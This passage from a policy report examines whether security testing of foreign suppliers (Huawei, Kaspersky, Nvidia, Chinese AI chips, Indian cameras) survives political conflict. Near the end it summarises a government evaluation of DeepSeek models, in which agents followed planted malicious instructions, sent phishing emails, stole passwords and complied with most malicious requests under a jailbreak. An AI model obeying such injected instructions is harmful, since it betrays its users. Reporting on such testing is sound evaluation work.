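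HCSEC would have been safer with a two-year cash reserve in a British bank account. If each of its 39 staff cost £150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the reserve would have been about £12 million, far less than the billions that replacing a supplier can cost.

### A late letter and late hardware

Two of the four exceptions in 2020 were minor. HCSEC had not held some of its monthly progress meetings, and one employee was still waiting for clearance after 12 months because of the pandemic. The other two were that Huawei let the letter of authority lapse in December and delivered hardware late. Both would look more serious if the company or its government were hostile.

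If relations had been worse, Huawei could have left the next letter unsigned without announcing that it was ending inspection, and Beijing could have arranged this with a phone call. HCSEC's director would then have had no authority to hire anyone or buy equipment. A better letter would stay in force until both sides signed a new one.

The Board accepted the six late deliveries because they had done no harm, and HCSEC's staff saw no reason to complain. But Ernst & Young had reported similar delays in previous years, and Huawei had not fixed the problem. When a supplier has missed a deadline for years without consequence, auditors struggle to tell slow shipping from deliberate obstruction.

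The simplest remedy is to bar operators from installing a product until the auditors have received it, so that delay costs the supplier money. Britain's April 2023 rule on evaluating Huawei equipment before use comes close to this. The remedy works only while the supplier still wants to sell something.

### Choosing what to examine

The contractual matter that limited the NCSC's choice of products in 2020 arose from uncertainty about the bill that would let ministers restrict Huawei. The political dispute had therefore started to affect the inspections, although HCSEC was otherwise working normally.

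The Board objected and recorded that "Huawei understands the Oversight Board's position", which does not show that Huawei agreed to it. In open hostility, a company could dispute every request involving a sensitive product and let HCSEC carry on with harmless ones. HCSEC would produce almost as many reports, but they would be much less useful. The auditors' right to choose what to inspect therefore needs to be written into law or the operators' purchase contracts, so that the supplier can't renegotiate it later.

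### Skill and publication

Ernst & Young did not assess HCSEC's technical skill, so the NCSC did, and found that it had improved in 2019. The NCSC was judging a centre whose work it directed, but HCSEC's discoveries support the verdict. HCSEC's weakness was its size. Six people resigned during 2019, and at one point it had only 34 staff. New recruits typically waited six months for clearance. If ten analysts had left in a crisis, HCSEC could hardly have replaced them before the crisis ended. Analysts would also have reason to leave once the government had decided to remove the equipment they specialised in.

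The Board's last two reports had no secret annex, so the public could read its full analysis and any expert could check the reasoning. That made the verdicts much more credible. But the terms of reference did not require publication, and they let the National Security Adviser decide who received the reports. The government could therefore stop publishing them without breaking any rule, and it later did.

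A legal duty to publish would have been harder to abandon. It would also have helped the supplier, because a company under political attack may want the public to see a favourable result.

### When the supplier does not repair

The HCSEC Oversight Board could withhold its assurance, but it had no power to fine Huawei or halt sales. In early 2019 Levy had not seen a "credible plan" from Huawei for improving its engineering. That April he raised the possibility of banning the company from Westminster, the seat of government. In its report covering 2019, the Board still had no confidence that Huawei could complete the improvements it had proposed. In January 2020 ministers let Huawei stay anyway, within limits.

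Huawei responded better to specific demands than to general ones. In 2020, it repaired the reported flaws, but its software did not improve overall. An inspection scheme should probably make sales conditional on specific repairs by set dates, such as replacing a certain operating system by a certain month, rather than on broad promises about culture.

### Taking the politics out of the test

The mobile industry has tried to build a security test that no government controls. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which is open to vendors from any country. Security companies audit how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and accredited laboratories then run standard tests on particular products. The GSMA publishes the results but does not certify anyone. 5Gradar's *Huawei 5G kit passes first round of the GSMA's NESAS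 security audit* reports that Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia all passed the first round of process audits in 2020. Around that time, some governments were telling operators to remove Huawei equipment.

The scheme's results list has 58 product evaluations, from January 2020 to May 2024:

| Vendor | Product evaluations |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 27 |
| ZTE | 16 |
| Ericsson | 8 |
| Nokia | 6 |
| Samsung | 1 |

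The two Chinese vendors account for almost three-quarters of the evaluations, probably because they have the most to prove. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, did 14 of the 43 evaluations of their products, and a foreign ministry might not trust those results. But in seven cases, the American laboratory Palindrome Technologies also tested the same version of the same ZTE product within a few months, and it passed there too. Testing in rival countries is a cheap way to make a result more believable, and it would still work if one country stopped recognising the other's laboratories.

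NESAS is weaker than HCSEC in some important ways. The vendor decides which products to submit, and the laboratories depend on vendors for business. One company, atsec, offers on its *Telecommunication Industry* page to help vendors "navigate these audits and tests successfully". HCSEC drew the same complaint about dependence, but it had cleared staff and a yearly audit of its independence. NESAS tests check a product against a baseline, whereas HCSEC's analysts looked for new ways to attack it. Huawei's 5G base stations passed in January and December 2020, a year in which HCSEC still found the company's software quality unsatisfactory. The products may not have been identical, but a pass clearly did not mean that the NCSC would have been satisfied.

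The EU wants a single certificate valid in every member state. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for common schemes, and in 2021 the European Commission asked the EU's cyber security agency to draft one for 5G. Meanwhile, countries have taken different approaches. Finland and Germany disagree about which network functions are critical, mostly in the radio network, according to PwC's *The practical pitfalls of the EU's ENISA 5G Security Requirements*. A vendor may therefore have to pay for overlapping tests.

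### Germany tests, then decides separately

Germany has gone further than most countries in making neutral tests compulsory. Its telecommunications law lets operators of high-risk networks use critical components only after a recognised body has tested and certified them, as Euro Security's *Bitkom* (2025) explains. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has run a national certification programme based on NESAS since July 2022. According to the BSI's *Public 5G Networks*, the duty to certify new critical components in public 5G networks began on 1 January 2026, and the BSI also accepts two other schemes, including the Common Criteria.

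Germany's draft security rules required source code inspection, but the final version dropped it after criticism from companies and others. ECIPE's *The Eternal Sunshine of an Engineer's Mind* welcomed the change, arguing that reading millions of lines wastes skilled people's time because networks run the compiled binaries. HCSEC had responded to the same problem with binary equivalence. Germany's choice made testing cheaper and easier to apply to every vendor, but less thorough.

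Industry still finds the procedure burdensome. In July 2026 Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, asked for a leaner and faster one that recognises international standards.

The German government decided what to do about Huawei through a different process. German law lets the interior ministry prohibit individual components, and the ministry was reviewing those already installed, as Pinsent Masons reported. According to press reports summarised in a Bundestag question, the ministry was considering a plan in 2023 that would have required operators to cut Chinese equipment to 25% of their access networks by October 2026 and remove all of it from the Berlin and Cologne/Bonn regions.

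The agreement of July 2024 was milder. Operators have to remove Huawei and ZTE from the 5G core by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they have to replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems, which control antennas and base stations, according to heise online's *5G networks*. The government put these terms into contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica and in exchange closed its proceedings against them, as it later told the Bundestag.

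Test results do not seem to have played a part in Germany's decision. Nancy Faeser, the interior minister, said officials had examined the risks very carefully. She cited sabotage, espionage and "one-sided dependencies", as ABC News' *Germany to bar Chinese companies' components from core parts of its 5G* reports, but did not mention a failed test. Five months earlier, a Swedish laboratory had found that iMaster MAE, Huawei's software for managing radio networks, conformed to the NESAS standard. Laboratories kept testing the product, and atsec evaluated a new version in May 2026.

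In June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz complained that China largely keeps European companies out of its own networks, an objection that laboratory testing could not resolve. He said that, with security concerns as well, there was no reason to let Chinese manufacturers in (Deutsche Welle, 2026).

The dispute now extends to base stations, which the 2024 agreement mostly left alone. The network regulator has drafted a new list that classes every function of a 5G base station as critical, and the interior ministry is considering wider bans on that basis, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *5G* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks* reports that a ministry spokesperson justified the review by citing a "turning point in security policy".

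The same list determines which components need a certificate and which ones the ministry may prohibit, so a Huawei base station could pass every required test and still have to be removed. All the operators oppose the change. According to a member of parliament, Deutsche Telekom uses Chinese technology in nearly 60% of its base stations. The company warned that the change would put service quality at risk and said it assumes the 2024 agreement still holds.

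## Whether test results still count once relations break down

In March 2022, more than two years before its agreement on Huawei, Germany advised people to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, without citing anything wrong with the products. Kaspersky had let outsiders examine its code for more than three years.

Its case bears on the first disagreement between the three positions, over whether technical evidence changes what governments decide during a conflict. People who would choose suppliers by country expect such evidence to make little difference, while those who want lasting inspection arrangements need it to make some, since otherwise inspections would not be worth paying for.

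### Kaspersky opens its code

Kaspersky, founded in Moscow in 1997, had about 9% of the American consumer security market by early 2014, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026). In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using its products because of alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Fortune (2017) reports that the company responded by offering independent reviews of its source code and internal processes and promising three "transparency centers" in the United States, Europe and Asia.

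Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in November 2018 and began moving the processing of European users' data to the city at the same time. Governments and corporate customers could examine the source code, software updates and threat detection rules. According to Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative status update*, visitors could also build the software from source, with help from the company's experts, and compare the result with the version on public sale. This is a form of binary equivalence, which HCSEC spent about eight years trying to get from Huawei. A later list has eleven centres, including one in Woburn, Massachusetts.

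The centres gave outsiders less access than HCSEC had. Visitors came for a limited time and worked with the supplier's staff present, whereas HCSEC's permanent analysts returned to the same products year after year. Antivirus programs also change much faster than base stations, so a visitor's findings become outdated sooner.

### Germany's warning of March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Nineteen days later BSI, the German security agency that also runs the country's 5G certification programme, recommended replacing all Kaspersky antivirus software. BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) rated the risk as high, the fourth level on its scale.

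The BSI reasoned that any antivirus program needs far-reaching permissions on the computer it protects and a permanent encrypted connection to its maker's servers that the customer cannot check. Using it safely therefore depends on trusting the maker and its ability to act independently. The BSI also pointed to the conduct of Russia's military and intelligence services and to Russian threats against the EU, NATO and Germany. A Russian company might attack its customers willingly or under duress, or hackers might use its software for an attack without the company's knowledge.

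The warning cites no flaw or backdoor and does not mention the transparency centres. It was advice, and German public bodies remained free to use the software, according to BSI's answers to common questions. BSI also told companies to have a replacement ready before switching Kaspersky off, since an unprotected network might be in more danger than one still running it.

Journalists from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk later obtained about 370 pages of the agency's files, and BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* summarises what they found. The BSI started to consider the question barely a week after the invasion. When Kaspersky wrote to ask for its support, the agency's president told staff not to reply. Officials weighed the transparency centres in the company's favour, but worried that Kaspersky might no longer control its own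 software, because Russia was not a state governed by law. The interior ministry became involved and probably pushed for a warning. Kaspersky had three hours to comment on the draft. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who read the files, concluded that the agency "clearly worked from the result".

Three hours is far too little time for a company to produce technical evidence, so the BSI clearly did not expect such evidence to change its mind. The warning could still be reasonable, because a war can reduce the share of the risk that an audit covers.

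Suppose, using invented figures, that officials see a 2% chance that an antivirus program already contains hidden malicious code, and a 1% chance that Moscow will order a malicious update in the coming year. A clean audit that would have caught 80% of such code lowers the first figure to about 0.4%. The total risk falls from about 3% to 1.4%, a reduction of more than half. If war raises the chance of an order to 10%, the same audit lowers the total from about 12% to 10.4%, a reduction of roughly an eighth. The audit now removes a smaller share of the risk, even though officials trust the auditors as much as before, because war has increased a risk that the auditors could never measure.

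### What the German courts decided

Kaspersky's German subsidiary went to court within a week of the warning. The administrative court in Cologne refused an urgent order against the BSI on 1 April 2022, and the higher court in Münster rejected the appeal on 28 April. The higher court held that the warning was lawful and "not politically motivated", as translated in BornCity's *OLG court ruling*.

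Under the Münster court's reasoning, technical evidence could make little difference. The law let the BSI warn about a product only if there were sufficient signs that a security gap made it dangerous. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, the judges held that antivirus programs have such a gap because of the way they work, and noted that every maker's products had at some point blocked computers or sent data to the maker unnoticed. On that reading, any antivirus program has the required gap, and the threat from Russia set Kaspersky apart. Even a perfect code review would not have removed the gap, because the gap was the access the program needs to do its job.

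Kaspersky then took its complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court, which on 2 June 2022 refused to hear it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) explains that the lower courts had made only a summary review, as courts do in urgent cases. The ordinary courts still needed to examine how secure the software was, in full proceedings that were not obviously hopeless. The judges also found that the company's figures for lost revenue differed considerably from its earlier ones.

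This was an invitation to bring the technical evidence before a court. heise online's *Kaspersky* reports that in February 2026, almost four years later, the Cologne court knew of no such case. The company may have feared losing, or a long and expensive case. Its complaint that officials ignored the evidence would be stronger if Kaspersky had used the one procedure in which judges would have had to examine the evidence.

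### More audits, the same warning

Kaspersky kept collecting audits. In January 2026 its European public affairs director sent the BSI a new set, which Michels later forwarded to members of the Bundestag in *Kaspersky-Warnung*. An outside audit covering August 2024 to July 2025 had found that the company's process for developing and releasing its antivirus databases was protected against tampering. The certification company TÜV Austria had renewed its approval of how Kaspersky transmits and stores suspicious files. A study commissioned by the Tyrol chamber of commerce found that Kaspersky met or exceeded industry benchmarks on 57 of 60 criteria, the best result of any company it compared. Michels added that Spain's national cryptology centre had listed Kaspersky products in its "high" security category.

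Michels also argued that in almost four years nobody had reported an incident confirming the BSI's fears, even in wartime. Like the NCSC's incident figures, this is weak evidence about a state that is saving its access for a war, but it counts against the idea that Moscow would use the software as soon as it had a reason.

Kaspersky also had a legal argument, because a new provision requires the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. The company had used freedom of information law to obtain minutes of a meeting of the agency's leaders on 8 December 2025. At the meeting, one department head argued that the facts had not changed and that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason, and the vice-president agreed. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the legal unit had pointed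 out the risk of a lawsuit. Kaspersky is a party to the dispute and chose which passages to quote, so this account may be incomplete.

Kaspersky thought the new audits changed the facts, but the BSI's reasons concerned Russia's war and Russia's power over its companies, and the war was still going on. In February 2026 the agency told heise online that its reasons had not changed.

The warning hurt Kaspersky commercially, much as a ban might have. Its German business fell by about 80%, according to a Spiegel report cited by bne IntelliNews, and its staff in the country fell from roughly 100 to 60. Its centres remained open and inspections continued, but the results no longer had much influence on decisions in Germany.

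### The American ban and the offer it rejected

The American case against Kaspersky began before the war, in August 2021, when the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review the company's sales in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) describes nearly three years of proceedings, including a subpoena, several meetings, a preliminary decision in October 2023 and a written reply from Kaspersky in January 2024. Kaspersky had far longer to respond than the three hours it got in Germany, but it still lost. It had to stop new sales to Americans on 20 July 2024 and software updates on 29 September.

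The department was explicit that it was not judging quality. The danger lay in whether the products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States". It gave three grounds:

- Kaspersky is under Russian jurisdiction and has to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, an obligation that the company did not dispute.
- The software can collect sensitive data from users' computers.
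- The company could install malicious software, or hold back the updates that recognise a new virus.

Kaspersky had proposed much more than its transparency centres. Its *A shield of trust* describes an outside reviewer, reporting to a local regulator, that would check code and updates before they reached customers. In the strictest version, the reviewer could block any update and would sign the ones it approved. It would have the complete source code with its history, and a copy of the company's build environment so that it could compile the software itself. Local staff would process local data and write some of the malware detection rules.

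A reviewer who could stop malicious updates would have dealt with the objection that defeated HCSEC-style inspection in Australia, where Gilding feared being one update away from an attack. The reviewer would also protect against future orders from Moscow. The review's usefulness would depend on speed, since detection rules can change daily and a slow check would leave customers exposed to new viruses.

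The department gave two answers in public. The first was that reviewers cannot examine an update that Kaspersky never sends. If Russian hackers released a new virus and Kaspersky's engineers in Moscow were told to keep quiet about it, reviewers would have nothing to block. The proposal partly addressed this, because local analysts might have noticed the virus themselves. The second answer was that Kaspersky could help Russian intelligence without sending anything malicious. Its software detects which devices run which programs, and its researchers find new flaws in those programs, so the company could tell Russian intelligence whom to attack and how.

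These are good objections, but the department also complained that none of the measures was "completely effective", a standard that no inspection could meet for any supplier. The department applied it to a company subject to a state that it classes as a foreign adversary, so the company's ties to that state had mostly determined the decision before the technical proposals came up.

Kaspersky wrote that its proposal was "simply ignored". The department says it considered the proposed measures individually and together in an appendix, which it withheld because the appendix contains confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't check the most detailed technical reasoning in the case. If the confidential information belongs to Kaspersky, the company could help by publishing its own part. In its statement on the ban, Kaspersky (2024) blamed the geopolitical climate and "theoretical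 concerns".

Other governments made different choices about Kaspersky. Canada removed it from official mobile devices in 2023, and Australia ordered it off government systems in 2025. Romania stopped public bodies from buying Russian antivirus products. If Spain listed Kaspersky for high-security use, as Michels wrote, then a NATO member examined the product during the war and found it acceptable. Since the software was much the same everywhere, the governments must have differed in how they saw Russia and how exposed they thought they were.

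### China summons Nvidia

China has had similar worries about an American supplier. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to meet earlier American limits. In July Washington promised to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents, according to TRT World (2025).

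The regulator cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. It said its suspicions rested on American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and on American AI experts having revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for locating them and shutting them down remotely. Its statement did not specify the documents it wanted. *China Investigates NVIDIA’s H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025), citing the New York Times, reported that the regulator asked for technical details on whether the hardware allowed location tracking or remote disablement.

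Neither ground is a test result. The lawmakers' proposals concerned what future chips should contain and had not become a rule. The second ground, the experts' claim, would have been real evidence if the regulator had named the experts or described the mechanism. China had plenty of H20s to take apart, but the regulator does not seem to have published any findings about them.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and on 5 August it published a post in English and Chinese saying that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* reports that the company also asked American policymakers to drop the idea of kill switches. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny having backdoors in its chips, and no independent inspection supported the denial.

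Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August the Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20. The notices must have started around the time of the summons, before anyone could have examined much of Nvidia's answer. They were strongest about government and national security work, where a security agency would be strictest, so they are some evidence that the worry was genuine.

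### The H200 and Beijing's slow approvals

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China in return for a 25% cut for the American government. About a month later Beijing reportedly told Chinese technology companies to pause purchases. According to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*, officials were reviewing the import conditions to avoid undermining Chinese chipmakers. They were considering requiring companies that bought H200s to also buy a set share of domestic chips.

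A quota would not make a hidden switch in an H200 any less dangerous, although Huawei chips in the same data centre might keep part of the centre running. The quota makes much more sense as help for Chinese manufacturers, who could already make chips for running AI models but were behind in chips for training them.

Chinese companies had reportedly wanted more than two million H200s for 2026, but sales stayed very low. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and the company assumed no sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, attributes the low sales in November partly to Beijing being slow to approve buyers while it promoted domestic chips.

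Many Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips in data centres in South-east Asia. A company that feared remote shutdown would gain nothing by using the same chips in Malaysia, where its data would also be outside China. This does not prove that officials were indifferent to the risk, because Beijing may have had less control over what companies rented abroad.

The American side of the trade also had a security review, in which the Commerce Department had to vet the Chinese companies that would handle the H200. It approved one called New Matrix. New York Times reporters went to its listed address in Beijing and found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company's owners had ties to a private equity fund on the Entity List. A second approved company, Maginfra, also appeared to have a deserted office. Washington had scrutinized Kaspersky for nearly three years before banning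 it, but it approved these buyers even though a visit to their offices would have raised doubts. The comparison is imperfect because Kaspersky was a supplier and these companies were customers, but it suggests that a government's strictness depends partly on what it wants from the sale.

### China's list of "secure and reliable" chips

On 26 May 2026, two Chinese state evaluation centres published the first list of AI chips to pass the country's "secure and reliable" assessment. The list has nine chips from seven makers, all Chinese. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that the certificates last three years and give the chips access to critical sectors.

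| Maker | Chips on the list |
|---|---|
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

The assessment covers a product's core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, from design and manufacturing to supply and maintenance, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). A foreign chip could do well on safeguards but badly on sustainability, because Washington had already stopped sales of the H20 once and might do so again. The assessment therefore tests for dependence, the part of the Australian argument that code review could never address.

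That is a legitimate concern for a buyer, but it also means a government can use the list to exclude foreign products without finding a flaw in them. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) describes the assessment as part of a policy of replacing foreign technology in government agencies and state-owned companies, starting with processors, operating systems and servers. All nine chips received Level I, and the two centres announced no higher certification for any AI chip.

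The list omitted the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon (often called China's Nvidia), Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin. They may have failed the assessment or not applied. If the centres rejected any of them on technical grounds, the assessment does more than favour home industry. Huawei, which British officials restricted as a high-risk vendor, was one of only two makers with two chips on the list. Both governments were judging whether they could rely on the company, and their answers depended heavily on which state could give it orders.

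### India makes everyone submit

India responded to bad relations with China by testing more. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020, and the next year a minister told parliament that about a million cameras in government institutions came from Chinese companies. The government adopted security rules for internet-connected surveillance cameras in 2024 and brought them into force in April 2025. Makers from any country must submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories before they can sell new models.

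India's rules formally require the same test of every supplier, which is close to what Huawei had asked for in Europe, but Chinese makers had a harder time in practice. A Reuters investigation in May 2025 reported that Xiaomi's application had stalled because the laboratory wanted more registration details about two of the company's contract manufacturers in China. Xiaomi said it had been told that this requirement covered applications from countries that share a land border with India. About seven weeks after the rules took effect, the laboratories had finished 35 applications, only one of them from a foreign company.

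South Korean and American makers also complained about limited laboratory capacity, slow factory inspections and having to hand over source code, so the delays did not affect only Chinese companies. A count taken after seven weeks is weak evidence of how the scheme would work once it settled down. Still, a company can be blocked before its products are tested, as Xiaomi was when officials did not let testing of its cameras begin.

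The rules also gave Indian manufacturers an advantage, although an analyst quoted by Reuters estimated that about 80% of camera components in India came from China. Laboratories that read the source code of an Indian-branded camera may therefore be inspecting a good deal of Chinese technology. A ban on Chinese brands alone would have missed that technology, which is a point in favour of testing.

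### Security, industry or bargaining

Governments cite security in all of these cases except the H200, where the reported reason was industrial. Critics usually suspect protectionism or a bargaining move. Officials can have several motives at once, but the explanations predict different behaviour.

If security is the main motive, restrictions should be tightest where a compromised product could do the most harm and should not depend on who profits. Germany's warning fits this fairly well. The BSI did not recommend any replacement, and it told households that they were probably the least likely targets. The government also had to explain to the Bundestag why it had not warned about Protelion, a German company with Russian origins. It said a deeper investigation was not called for because the BSI had no information that the federal administration planned to use the product. This suggests that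 Russian origins alone were not enough to prompt a warning, and that the number and importance of the users also mattered.

If the limits are industrial policy, they should depend on how well domestic competitors are doing. Because of the quota plan, Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits this explanation better than any other. The clearest further evidence would be officials letting companies buy Nvidia chips for training while Chinese ones are inadequate, then stopping them once Huawei catches up. In that case, fear of backdoors couldn't be the main reason for the limits.

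A government that is bargaining should be willing to lift a restriction in exchange for something unrelated to the product. Beijing summoned Nvidia only weeks after Washington reopened sales of the H20 chip, so it may have wanted to show that it did not need the chips, perhaps to obtain better ones. The timing would also make sense if a security agency had no reason to act until sales resumed. If Beijing dropped its objections after winning a trade concession, with the same chip and no new test, that would be strong evidence of bargaining, but the Kaspersky case shows little sign of that so far. The US Treasury removed one former Kaspersky executive from its sanctions list in December 2025, but the ban on the software stayed.

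One way to judge India's scheme is to compare how long its laboratories take to test similar cameras from Chinese, Korean and Indian makers, and what share of each pass. If Chinese cameras wait longer but pass about as often, the scheme is mostly acting as a barrier, whereas a higher failure rate on published technical grounds would mean it is working as a test.

Governments could settle much of this argument by announcing in advance what evidence would change their minds. The BSI could name conditions under which it would withdraw its warning even if the war continued, such as giving a reviewer the power to block updates. If it thinks no technical measure would be enough, it could say so, and Kaspersky could stop paying for audits aimed at Germany. China's regulator could publish what it asked Nvidia for and whether the answers satisfied it. But a government that wants to keep the issue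 open for trade talks has a reason to avoid such commitments.

| Case | Access | Technical finding | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky in Germany | Source code, updates and builds open to visitors from 2018 | No flaw cited | Advice to replace it, March 2022, kept in 2026 | Russia's war and pressure on Russian companies |
| Kaspersky in the United States | Offer of a reviewer able to block updates | No misuse cited | Ban, June 2024 | Russian jurisdiction and the software's deep access |
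| Nvidia H20 in China | Documents demanded from Nvidia | None published | Companies discouraged from buying, August 2025 | Alleged tracking and shutdown functions |
| Nvidia H200 in China | No inspection reported | None published | Purchases paused, then few approvals | Reportedly to protect domestic chipmakers |
| AI chips on China's list | Assessment by two state centres | Nine Chinese chips passed | Easier entry to critical sectors | Security and reliable supply |
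| Cameras in India | Hardware and source code required | 35 applications finished by late May 2025, one of them foreign | New models need approval before sale | Fear of spying |

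## Whether testing can do without the supplier's cooperation

HCSEC's analysts could read Huawei's source code only because Huawei sent it, and visitors to Kaspersky's centres could read Kaspersky's only because the company let them in. A conflict tends to end that kind of access. Chinese engineers could examine the inside of Nvidia's H20 without Nvidia's cooperation, because Chinese companies already owned plenty of the chips and a laboratory could take some apart.

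If auditors could test systems well enough without the supplier's cooperation, conflict between governments would matter much less to them. Such tests come surprisingly close to good enough for AI models that developers publish. For chips, auditors can answer some questions well this way, but seldom the ones that worry security agencies most.

### Taking chips apart

TechInsights is a company in Ottawa, Canada, whose business is taking apart other companies' chips. Engineers who do this work dissolve the packaging, photograph the circuits layer by layer under a microscope and compare them with chips from known factories. Since 2023 the company has uncovered much that Huawei would have preferred to keep secret, according to Bloomberg's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025).

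In October 2025 it reported on several samples of the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) explains. The chips also contained parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already come to similar conclusions about Huawei's suppliers, according to Gülen (2025), in *What did TechInsights find in Huawei’s chips to get banned by China?*

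The American rule of 2020 was meant to stop factories like TSMC's from making chips for Huawei, so the finding suggested that the sanctions had gaps. It could not show how the chips reached Huawei, because a die looks the same whichever route it took. Analysts point to loopholes and to stocks that Chinese companies bought before some of the restrictions took effect.

Teardowns suit questions about origin, because the chips in a production run come from the same factory and a few samples are usually enough. A foreign customer considering Ascend chips can use the answer too, since it now knows that Huawei has relied on parts that Washington is trying to cut off. A teardown can also check a maker's claims about a design. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip in which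 Huawei stacks two dies under the name LogicFolding. The lower die holds mostly cache memory and input and output circuits, so Huawei may have stacked less of the logic than the name suggests.

Security questions are much harder. To find a hidden switch, engineers would have to work out what billions of transistors do. Even if they found nothing in their sample, they would learn little about whether a particular unit in a ministry had been altered. Buying on the open market at least stops the maker from choosing which units the laboratory tests, as Huawei could with HCSEC.

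### Beijing blacklists an auditor

Six days after the news about the Ascend chips, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and thirteen others on its unreliable entity list, a register of foreign organisations that Beijing punishes for harming Chinese interests. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), TechInsights may not trade with China or make new investments there, and nobody in China may do business with it, especially by sending it data or sensitive information.

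Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reports that the ministry accused the listed organisations of military cooperation with Taiwan, of "malicious remarks concerning China" and of having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese companies". Most of the other organisations have defence projects, but TechInsights is not a defence contractor, so it was probably listed for its work on Huawei.

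American sanctions affected HCSEC in 2019 because it belonged to Huawei, whereas Beijing deliberately targeted this auditor. Chinese law cannot stop engineers in Ottawa from opening a chip they already have, but it can deter people from selling them the next one. This deterrent matters more for AI chips, which Huawei sells mainly to Chinese data centres, than for phones, which a traveller can buy in a shop and carry home.

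The teardowns have continued. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis opened its own laboratory and began with another Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that the chip's finest wiring repeats every 32.5 nanometres and that its transistors are 38% less dense than those of 18A, Intel's advanced manufacturing process. A government that wants to end this work has to punish each laboratory separately, and a laboratory without Chinese customers loses little. A firm that does sell to Chinese chipmakers now has to consider the penalty it could face for a finding on Huawei. Global Trade Alert's *China* gives no end date for the listing of TechInsights and its nine subsidiaries.

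### Running a published model on one's own computers

Open-weight AI models are easier to test without permission than any chip, because everyone who downloads one gets an exact copy. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for this testing. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (sets of tasks with scored answers).

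NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models did worse than American models in almost every area. The testers set the models up as agents, which can read a user's email and run programs, and planted malicious instructions in the material. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the leading American models, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model drops its refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

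The announcement was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the testing as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also runs the export controls against China, so the officials who test Chinese products answer to the person who restricts trade with their makers. The obvious worry with CAISI is influence from its own government, whereas critics of HCSEC worried about influence from the supplier.

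Anyone who doubts CAISI's findings can download the same models and repeat much of the work, which no outsider could do with HCSEC's. The problem of binary equivalence, which occupied HCSEC for years, also largely disappears. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compare it with the checksum of the file the testers used. If the two match, the company is running the model they tested.

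### Hidden tests and developers' own scores

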